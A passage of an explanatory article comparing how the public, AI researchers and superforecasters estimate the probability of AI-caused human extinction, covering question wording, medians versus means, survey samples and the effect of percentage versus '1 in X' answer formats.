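# Identical AI extinction questions put to the public, AI researchers and trained forecasters

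## Who is being compared, and what makes two questions identical?

Most estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. The event has never happened, so researchers cannot calculate its chance from past frequencies and instead collect people's judgments. They have asked AI researchers, specialists in other large risks, forecasters with good records and ordinary adults. The two most quoted figures are about 5 percent for AI researchers and below 1 percent for superforecasters, who are selected for their excellent records on short-term forecasting questions.

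Estimates of extinction risk from the public and from AI researchers are hard to compare when the two groups answered different questions. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It compared their median answer, 15 percent, with a figure of around 5 to 10 percent from a survey of AI researchers, and judged the two "not obviously very out of step". The researchers' range fits the 2022 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. But the researchers in that survey estimated the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no date attached. Because their question covered more outcomes and an unlimited period, the size of the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how far the groups agree.

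A matched question avoids this because two or more groups receive the same event, definition, time horizon and answer format. Such questions are rare for AI extinction, and even a perfect match does not settle who the respondents are.

### The groups

Samples of the general public usually come from websites where people sign up to answer surveys for money. Rethink Priorities used one called Prolific, and kept 2,407 of 2,503 respondents after checks for consent and attention. It then modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and adjusted the estimates to match the US adult population. Such an adjustment can correct for having too few older Republicans in the sample, for example, but it can't do much about unmeasured traits, such as how much people enjoy filling in surveys.

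The "public" also differs from one study to the next. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey in 2022 alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. For its later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute recruited participants from its own earlier research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of about 1,400 of them, many chosen because they had been especially engaged, weighted to resemble the US population. Both groups probably think harder about a forecasting question than a typical poll respondent does.

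In the large surveys, AI researchers are people who have published at AI conferences or in AI journals. For the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. These respondents know the technology well but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no known skill at forecasting.

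Forecasting studies recruit domain experts for their knowledge of a particular risk. The XPT's 80 experts included specialists in nuclear war, biological risks and climate as well as AI. Only 29 AI experts answered its question on AI extinction. LEAP's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. A headline about "AI experts" could refer to any of these groups.

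It also matters who accepts the invitation and who stays. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of their responding experts had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common, against 14 percent of those they had invited. Reweighting the responses to correct for this made no meaningful difference to LEAP's early results, but those concerned AI progress and adoption, and the same may not hold for extinction. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites XPT dropout rates of 51 percent for the experts and 19 percent for the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on this sample.

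Superforecasters are the most precisely defined group. Murphy and colleagues apply the term to people who finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The company behind that site keeps the list, and LEAP recruited its 60 superforecasters from it. The XPT had 89. Superforecasters' record rests mainly on political and economic questions that were resolved within a couple of years, so it is at best indirect evidence of skill at forecasting to 2100.

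The groups also differ in how much work they do before answering, so the same question can draw a first reaction from one group and a considered forecast from another. Rethink Priorities told respondents that its survey would take about four minutes and paid them roughly $0.76. In LEAP's first three rounds, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. In the XPT, specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months and were paid for persuasive arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

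### Median and mean

Comparing the groups requires a single number for each, commonly the median or the mean of its answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so half the group is at or below it. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered.

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 1, 1, 5, 20 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent. The mean is (1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 80) / 5 = 21.4 percent, which is more than four times the median and higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer changes from 80 to 99 percent, the mean rises to 25.2 percent and the median is still 5 percent.

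Answers about extinction tend to be lopsided in this way, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Comparing one group's mean with another's median can therefore show a large gap between groups that gave the same answers. Rethink Priorities warned that a mean alone would mislead readers of its poll and recommended showing the whole distribution. The XPT's organisers report medians, while Grace and colleagues report both means and medians. LEAP mostly uses medians but switches to means when respondents divide 100 percent among several scenarios, because the medians need not add up to 100. Medians also hide the size of the worried minority. A group answering 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same median as the five people above.

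### What has to match

The first thing to compare is the event being forecast. In the XPT, it was human extinction or a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, according to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. One XPT team noted that uncontacted peoples alone may number about ten thousand, so a disaster that spared them would not count. Hadshar contrasts the XPT's definition with a question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, where the threshold was a loss of more than 95 percent of the population. Up to 400 million of today's roughly eight billion people could survive such an event.

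ESPAI adds disempowerment, meaning a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which everyone survives but machines permanently make all the important decisions could count in ESPAI but would not count in the XPT. "Extinction or disempowerment" is at least as probable as extinction alone, so a person with consistent beliefs will give ESPAI's wording an equal or higher number, though we can't infer from the wording how much higher.

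In the XPT and LEAP, a catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years, or roughly 800 million today. Most ways of going extinct would involve such a catastrophe, but most catastrophes of that size would leave billions of survivors, so an estimate for one event can't be used for the other.

Two questions can ask about the same event but name different causes. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and asked others about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. If a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count as extinction caused by AI advances but hardly as loss of control. The loss-of-control wording is narrower, so it should logically get lower numbers. Because the versions were assigned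 at random, a difference between the answers would reflect the wording or chance differences between the groups, rather than the kind of person asked.

Some questions leave out the cause of extinction and add a condition. In a survey after the tournament, the XPT's organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to replace human labour at low cost, had arrived by 2070. They then asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, without specifying that AI had to be responsible. Answers to conditional questions leave out the chance that the condition fails. Someone who thinks such AI has an even chance of arriving, and sees a 10 percent risk of extinction from it if it does and none otherwise, would correctly report 10 percent with the condition and 5 percent without it.

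A time horizon is the period within which the event must happen. The XPT used horizons of 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Rethink Priorities used 2100. Two of the three ESPAI questions had no limit, so respondents had to consider every future century in which AI might do the damage. The third covered the next 100 years, which meant until 2123 for someone answering in October 2023. The 23 years after 2100 matter to anyone who expects the dangerous systems to arrive late in the century.

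Two questions can also differ in their answer format. A respondent may type a percentage, complete a "1 in X" chance, or pick a phrase from a scale. Rethink Priorities offered phrases such as "not at all likely" in its April 2023 poll, then changed to percentages in June. One person may choose that phrase while thinking of zero and another while thinking of 3 percent, and no later calculation can tell their answers apart. With a percentage box, a person who believes the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.0001, which is awkward to type and easy to get wrong.

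There is good evidence that a question's format can change the answers even of people who are comfortable with numbers. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines will outdo humans at every task. They gave half the researchers a set of future years and asked for the probability by each, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The date with a 50% probability was 34 years away in the first version and 17 in the second. These forecasts were about when a technology would arrive, so the size of the effect may be different for questions about extinction.

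Information shown before a question can also change the answers. The June poll by Rethink Priorities also showed respondents the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which prominent AI researchers and executives had signed. Respondents who read that such people take extinction seriously may give a higher number than those who have not. LEAP deliberately supplies background data, which can be wrong. For a question on the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the organisers gave a starting value of 2 percent, but a later version of the source paper implied about 4 percent. Everyone in the panel saw the same starting value, so its groups can still be compared with each other, but not with people who saw a different value or none.

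The last feature is the survey date. XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. ESPAI's 2023 edition went out almost a year later, after GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI risk. If AI researchers in 2023 gave higher numbers than forecasters in 2022, some of the difference could come from events in between. Only repeating a question can show how much a group's answers change over time, and LEAP has begun to do this. Panelists in its eighth round again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

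### The main studies

The table compares four projects on these features and lists the XPT's public survey separately. The LEAP entry covers the ninth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which all three groups answered questions about catastrophe under both slow and rapid AI progress. "Matched" refers only to the question, not to respondents' time, discussion or payment.

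| Study and date | Groups | Event and cause | Time horizon | Answer format | Matched features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT, June to October 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 domain experts | Extinction (population below 5,000) caused by AI; separately, catastrophe caused by AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Percentage | Event, cause, horizon, format and date, between the two groups |
| XPT public survey, alongside the tournament | College graduates, largely UK and US | A subset of the XPT questions, including AI extinction | As in the XPT | Percentage, with odds in a separate test | Event, cause, horizon and format, with the XPT; no team discussion or written reasons |
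| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Percentage | One group only; same final year and format as the XPT, different date and setting |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 2,637 received one of the three extinction questions | Extinction or disempowerment, from AI advances or from loss of control | None, or 100 years | Percentage | One group only; random assignment among three wordings |
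| LEAP, ninth round, May to June 2026 | Domain experts, superforecasters, US public | Catastrophe caused by AI, under slow or rapid AI progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Percentage | Event, cause, condition, horizon, format and date, across all three groups; no extinction question |

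## What happened when all three groups got the same extinction question?

Of the projects in the table, only the XPT, with its public survey, asked all three groups the same question about human extinction caused by AI. The median estimate of the probability of such extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among the public and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The public's median was slightly below the experts' and about five times the superforecasters'.

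### How the tournament worked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his research team began looking for specialists in spring 2022. Their notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone who wasn't sure they qualified to apply anyway. Participants would need to spend at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy.

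The organisers also wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said about 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The organisers chose more specialists in AI than in climate because more of the questions were about AI. The final group had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

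Of the 59 questions, everyone had to answer the central ones about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions about topics such as spending on the largest AI training runs.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
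3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to change its members' minds.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout the tournament, producing more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster science is worth the added danger.

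Karger says his team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from people being annoyed by AI to everyone dying. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The organisers supplied background material with the question, including seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were exactly 5 percent, and the others were 10 percent, 0.05 percent and a range from 0 to 10 percent.

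### What the organisers paid for

For questions that would resolve within a few years, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They calculated these with a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Under the best-known such rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

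q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is lowest when p = q, and any other answer adds (p − q)² to it.

Scoring rules of this kind are not much help with extinction. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting it, and few people will work harder for a payment due in 2100. The penalty for misreporting such a small probability is also tiny. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.38 percent but writes 3 percent adds only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the expected penalty, on a scale where a completely wrong answer scores 1.

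The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded accuracy in those predictions. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers later became known. They paid one group of 500 for being right, paid a second for matching superforecasters' forecasts, and gave a third no incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, though it comes from questions on which superforecasters are known to be good.

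Hadshar lists incentives among the features that distinguish the XPT from ordinary expert surveys. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the published results mainly use participants' own forecasts, which carried no reward for accuracy on the long-run questions. The organisers did pay for good explanations, which teammates judged by vote, so participants had reasons to think hard and argue well. The 3 percent and the 0.38 percent are still opinions given without payment for accuracy.

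### The public survey

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. It asked them about extinction caused by AI and extinction from any cause. It did not ask for their reasons, which Williams regrets because some of their answers are hard to explain.

The graduates expected extinction much sooner than the other groups did, and far fewer births before it. Their median year for human extinction was 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. Their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, compared with 135 billion for the experts and 500 billion for the superforecasters. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born by the early 2090s, about four centuries before the group's median extinction date. Williams calls the 9 billion estimate overly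 pessimistic and points to a model in which at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200 even though fertility falls to 1.2 children per woman.

Medians can be inconsistent even when individuals' answers are consistent, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Still, many of the graduates probably answered each question without checking it against the rest, since a quick survey gives people little reason to check. In the tournament, participants had teammates who could point out that two answers were inconsistent.

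### The answers

The medians for AI below come from 88 superforecasters, and from 29 AI experts for extinction and 30 for catastrophe.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Public (college graduates) | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
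| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

AI experts gave the highest median estimate for every date, followed by the public and then the superforecasters, but the ratios between the groups change a lot. For 2030, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' and 20 times the public's. For 2050, the public's median is almost as high as the experts', and both are more than 30 times the superforecasters'. For 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' and one and a half times the public's.

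These ratios can be misleading on their own. The 200-fold difference for 2030 is between one in a million and one in 5,000, so all three groups thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely. The difference in percentage points is largest for 2100, where the ratio is smallest.

The public's median rises a thousandfold between 2030 and 2050, then only doubles over the next fifty years. The graduates may have expected the danger to arrive in the 2030s and 2040s, but a median can also jump like this when hardly anyone changes an answer. Suppose 51 of 101 people write 0.001 percent and the other 50 write 1 percent. The median is 0.001 percent, but if one person moves from the lower answer to the higher, it becomes 1 percent. A small shift would have much the same effect in a sample divided between people who think the idea absurd and people who write a small whole number.

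The public's answers about nuclear war also suggest that its 1 and 2 percent may be rough ways of writing "unlikely". The graduates gave the same medians for extinction through nuclear war as for AI, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. The nuclear experts in the tournament put the nuclear risk at about 0.5 percent by 2100, and the superforecasters put it at 0.07 percent. The same two numbers therefore placed the public above both other groups on nuclear war but between them on AI. When the institute later asked the same people to complete a "1 in X" chance instead, their median for AI extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 30 million.

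The median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 percent among the public, 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. The groups ranked in the same order on extinction from AI. But the 6 percent comes from all the experts, including specialists in nuclear war, biology and climate, while the 3 percent for AI comes from AI experts, so the two figures don't show that experts attribute half of the total risk to AI.

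The two tournament groups were closer on catastrophe. The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 20 percent among all the experts and 9 percent among the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups gave almost the same answer, about 0.004 percent, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts. Karger thinks it matters that the geological record gives forecasters a starting point for this risk. The agreement also counts against the idea that the experts simply gave higher numbers for everything.

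### Before and after the debates

The medians in the table date from the end of the tournament, after the experts and superforecasters had been arguing for months. The graduates answered without discussion, so their answers are better compared with those from the first stage, when participants forecast alone. At that stage, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6 percent among AI experts and 0.5 percent among superforecasters.

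The public's 2 percent still falls between these figures, but it is a third of the experts' answer instead of two thirds. Much of the near-agreement between the public and the AI experts therefore comes from the experts lowering their forecasts. Even the first-stage forecasts aren't perfectly comparable with the public's answers, because the tournament's participants had longer to think. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

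It is unclear whether debate caused the experts' forecast to fall from 6 to 3 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the narrowing of the gap would be statistically significant if every forecast were independent. But people who have argued in the same teams for months are not independent, and he preferred not to put much weight on the result. News during those months may also have had an effect. In the journal article, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially moved the other's views. That fairly describes the tournament as a whole, and the ratio between the two sides' forecasts on this question, which only fell from 12 to 8. In percentage points, though, the gap on AI extinction by 2100 fell by about half.

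### Disagreement inside the groups

The medians differ much less than the individual estimates do. In the institute's published data for AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters entered zero. The AI experts' estimates varied less and, apart from two very low answers, were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For 2030, even the AI experts' answers varied by a factor of about 10 billion. The graduates' answers varied by at least a factor of ten.

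The 100 billion figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Estimates of one in a billion and one in a trillion differ by a factor of a thousand, but anyone who gives either one is saying that extinction won't happen. Most of the superforecasters' spread is of this kind, since at least half of them gave 0.38 percent or less. The experts' disagreement was more substantial. Some specialists thought extinction by 2100 was very unlikely and others thought it was almost inevitable, so knowing that someone is an AI expert would not help much in guessing their estimate.

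### How far to trust the samples

A sample of college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, doesn't represent the general public in either country, let alone the world, though it is useful as the comparison group of ordinary people that the institute wanted. There is some reason to think that a broader sample would have given a higher number. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15 percent for the same final year, using the same answer format and a sample adjusted to match US adults. But its respondents answered six months after ChatGPT's release and had just read a statement about the risk of extinction, so it is unknown how much of the difference between 2 and 15 percent is due to education. The 2 percent is best described as the answer of college graduates in 2022.

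The AI expert figure is the median answer of only 29 people. If they were a random sample from a larger population of AI experts, the usual 95 percent interval for that population's median would run from about their 10th-lowest answer to about their 20th. Because their answers varied so widely, that range is very roughly 0.7 to 9 percent. The public's 2 percent is well inside it, so the XPT gives no good evidence that AI experts were more worried than graduates about extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below the range, but not by much.

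Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to do a four-month project. He says he would rather have started from a list of 2,000 people chosen in a defined way, much as Grace and colleagues start from published authors. Two reviewers examined the tournament report for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). In a later comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, The Unjournal judged, from an AI-assisted comparison of the report and the journal article, that the article did not include the further statistical measures and inference it had requested. The complaint seems reasonable for the AI questions, given how few experts answered them.

 

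The most common complaint about the experts is their connection with effective altruism. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The recruitment notice on the movement's forum probably contributed to this difference. Karger accepts the criticism and adds that the experts may also have been younger than people usually imagine.

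As a rough calculation, suppose that the same 42 percent applies to the AI experts, or 12 of the 29, and that those 12 gave the highest answers. Without them, the median would be the 9th-lowest answer in the full group, around 0.5 percent. On this extreme assumption, nearly all of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters would disappear, and the public would be the most worried of the three groups. The real effect is surely smaller, because some people who go to meetups are sceptical about AI risk and some who don't are alarmed. It may also be wrong to exclude people who go to meetups. Someone may have studied the arguments, concluded that AI is dangerous and only then gone to a meetup, and leaving that person out would bias the median downwards.

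Another possible problem is dropout, since only about 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters finished. But the superforecasters' medians for AI come from 88 people, so they must include the last forecasts of many who left. Dropout therefore had less effect on whose forecasts the medians include than on how much debate preceded each answer. Karger thinks it was a big problem for measuring changes of mind but not for the overall numbers, because those who stayed didn't change their minds much. That argument is less convincing for AI extinction by 2100, where the experts' median halved.

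The medians change depending on who is included. Hadshar gives separate figures for people who also answered a survey after the tournament. Among these, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent for the 78 superforecasters and 2 percent for the 21 AI experts, the same as the public's. The experts' median was still about nine times the superforecasters', so the gap between the two groups depends less on who is included than either median does.

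The list of earlier estimates in the background material may have influenced the answers as well. Participants with no firm view may choose a number near 5 percent after seeing it four times, and the AI experts' medians of 6 and then 3 percent fall on either side of it. But many of the experts had presumably seen these estimates before, and the superforecasters saw the same list and ended up far below those estimates. Measuring the list's effect would require running a version of the tournament without it.

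Participants have also complained about the quality of the debates. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one described working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comments suited such complex topics. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and some were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He also said that one can accuse any study of too little engagement, and that this one got more from its participants than earlier studies had. Poor debates would help explain why the groups didn't converge, but they can't explain the gap at the first stage, before any debate.

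All of these answers were given before ChatGPT was released. This matters little for comparing the groups, since none of them had seen it, but the estimates are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-run questions, it found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. People who learn that AI is moving faster than they expected might raise their estimates of the danger, and the three groups might not all raise them by the same amount.

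## Does the answer change when people give odds instead of percentages?

The college graduates in the XPT's public survey put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 2 percent when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 30 million when they later answered in the form "1 in X". As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried the "1 in X" format only on the public. If experts and superforecasters would react to it differently from the public, the ranking of the three groups depends partly on the format.

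### The follow-up survey

The respondents came from the same sample as before. They first read ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of a given event, such as human extinction by 2100, by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

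| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | The same as "1 in X" | Median after the examples | Size of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

The last column is the new X divided by the old X. For example, 30 million divided by 50 is 600,000. The two new medians are easy to mix up, but the median for extinction from AI must be the smaller chance, 1 in 30 million, because AI is only one possible cause of extinction.

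The new median makes AI extinction by 2100 a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. Yet the ratio of the median for AI extinction to the median for extinction from all causes changed little, from 40 percent in the first survey to 50 percent in the second. Perhaps people have a fairly stable sense of how risks compare but only a loose sense of their probabilities. That would fit Karger's explanation, in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and one in 300,000.

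### Format, examples and being asked twice

The institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, and it put the question to people who had already answered it. People who are asked again, this time with a list of rare events, may conclude that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

The format may itself affect the answers. People mostly see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where the numbers tend to lie between 5 and 95, and "1 in X" chances in settings such as lotteries. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as lower when they read "5%" than when they read that it affects "1 in 20 people". Someone who finds 0.1 percent negligible but 1 in 1,000 alarming will probably name a smaller chance in the second format to express the same level of worry. This would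 lower the answers, but it is hard to believe that it could lower them by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The same paper advises communicators not to compare "1 in X" figures that have different denominators, but respondents had to compare such figures to use the list of examples. A hurried reader can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. Anyone who made this mistake while trying to express serious concern would have lowered the median.

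The evidence that the examples matter is more direct. Karger told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that when the institute surveyed the public again with the rarest examples removed, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Their answers therefore depended mainly on where the researchers had ended the list. Karger wasn't sure whether these respondents had a poor grasp of small probabilities or were trying to say that the risk was very low.

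An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning new respondents to four versions of the question:

- a percentage, with no examples
- a percentage, with the ten examples written as percentages (about 0.0003 percent for lightning)
- a "1 in X" chance, with no examples
- a "1 in X" chance, with the ten examples.

Since nobody would answer twice, respondents couldn't be reacting to an earlier answer. A participant in an online discussion of the result suggested a sharper contrast. Before answering, one group would see rare events expressed as percentages, while the other would see only fairly common events expressed as "1 in X", such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter more than the format, the percentage group should give lower answers. If the format matters more, the "1 in X" group should.

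### How many people changed their answers?

The median could have fallen 600,000-fold even if half the respondents stuck to their first answer. The other half, who first answered 2 percent or less, could have later answered 1 in 30 million or less.

Older surveys suggest that the median answer can change greatly even when the wording doesn't. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how likely humans were to go extinct within 50 years from any cause. According to a later write-up, *public opinion about existential risk*, two samples of more than 200 people each got identical wording, but their medians were 1 percent and 0.00001 percent. That is a 100,000-fold difference, or 10,000-fold if the lower figure is 0.0001 percent, as it appears elsewhere in the write-up. Across his studies, however, the mean stayed between 11 and 18 percent,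 as did the share of respondents who put the chance at 50 percent or higher.

Greenberg's respondents chose from 18 options, six of which were below 1 percent. In the later survey, from July 2018, 395 Americans typed a percentage instead. For extinction within 50 years, 34 percent typed 0 and 19 percent typed 1, but only 5 percent typed a number in between. According to the write-up, many of the zeros may have come from people rounding to the nearest whole number.

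Rounding small probabilities to 1 percent can change the median only when more than half of respondents answer 1 percent or less. For the next 50 years, 58 percent did, and the median was 1 percent. If all of them really had a one-in-a-million chance in mind, a better format would have lowered the median to one in a million, even with every answer above 1 percent unchanged. For the next 100 years, only 36 percent answered 1 percent or less, so the same correction would have left the median at 5 percent.

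The XPT's public median of 2 percent is so near the bottom of the whole-number scale that rounding is a serious concern. But people can still enter tiny probabilities in a percentage box. The same graduates' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000, so many of them were willing to type small decimals or zero when they thought an event was that unlikely.

### Could 5 percent stand for a much smaller number?

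The follow-up survey also raised doubts about the 5 percent median for AI researchers. If graduates can write 2 percent and later settle on 1 in 30 million, perhaps researchers who write 5 percent also mean a tiny probability. Katja Grace, who has led every edition of ESPAI, argues against this interpretation in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

She starts with rounding. A researcher who believes 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number will enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She accepts that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent might be better written as tiny fractions, but correcting them would not change a median of 5 percent and would barely affect the mean. The same is true of the 100-year answers in the 2018 survey.

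This is convincing for people who round a number they already have in mind, but less so for people who start with a feeling and then look for a number to fit. Karger gave Rodriguez the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said that she was an optimist and put it at about 15 percent. She may have meant 15 percent. But if that is a number an optimist would give, some researchers could be writing 5 percent when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

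Grace also points to the rest of the distribution. If people who answered 5 percent meant less than 1 percent, it would be strange if the many researchers who answered 10 percent or 50 percent were all confused too. It would be just as strange if many researchers believed the risk was above 10 percent and hardly any believed it was around 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 version about "future AI advances" with no time limit, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Since the lower half of the answers can't average more than 5 percent, the upper half must average at least 27 percent. People who give answers that high are very unlikely to mean one in a million. The argument is weaker for those who answered exactly 5 percent, on whom the median depends.

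She also argues that if a few comparisons with rare events were enough to lower estimates for good, people who had thought more about AI should have met such comparisons and ended up with lower numbers. But researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. This is only moderate evidence, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their estimates could have started higher and then fallen.

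Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the enormous drop only once, and that even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. The tournament's results suggest she is right about reliability. Both the experts and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000. The graduates' new median for extinction from all causes combined was 1 in 15 million, which is 600 times lower. Unless the tournament's forecasters greatly overestimated the risk with the best historical record, the graduates' new answers were much too low.

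The researchers' 5 percent figure is unlikely to reflect a belief that the risk is really one in a million. It could still be several times too high, because Grace's arguments mostly rule out enormous errors and are much weaker against modest ones.

### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers too?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity in the online discussion, said the size of the drop had surprised the team, but that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had well-thought-out views on these risks, so the format was less likely to influence them. The superforecasters should also be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public. Their median answer for 2030 supports this, as they gave 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, in the percentage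 format.

The critic who had raised the problem agreed that experts would probably shift less than the public, and superforecasters less still. But a shift smaller than 600,000-fold could still be very large. The critic imagined the superforecasters' answers falling 1,000-fold and the experts' 10,000-fold, though only the public's fall was observed. Applying these two invented factors to the tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100 gives the following results.

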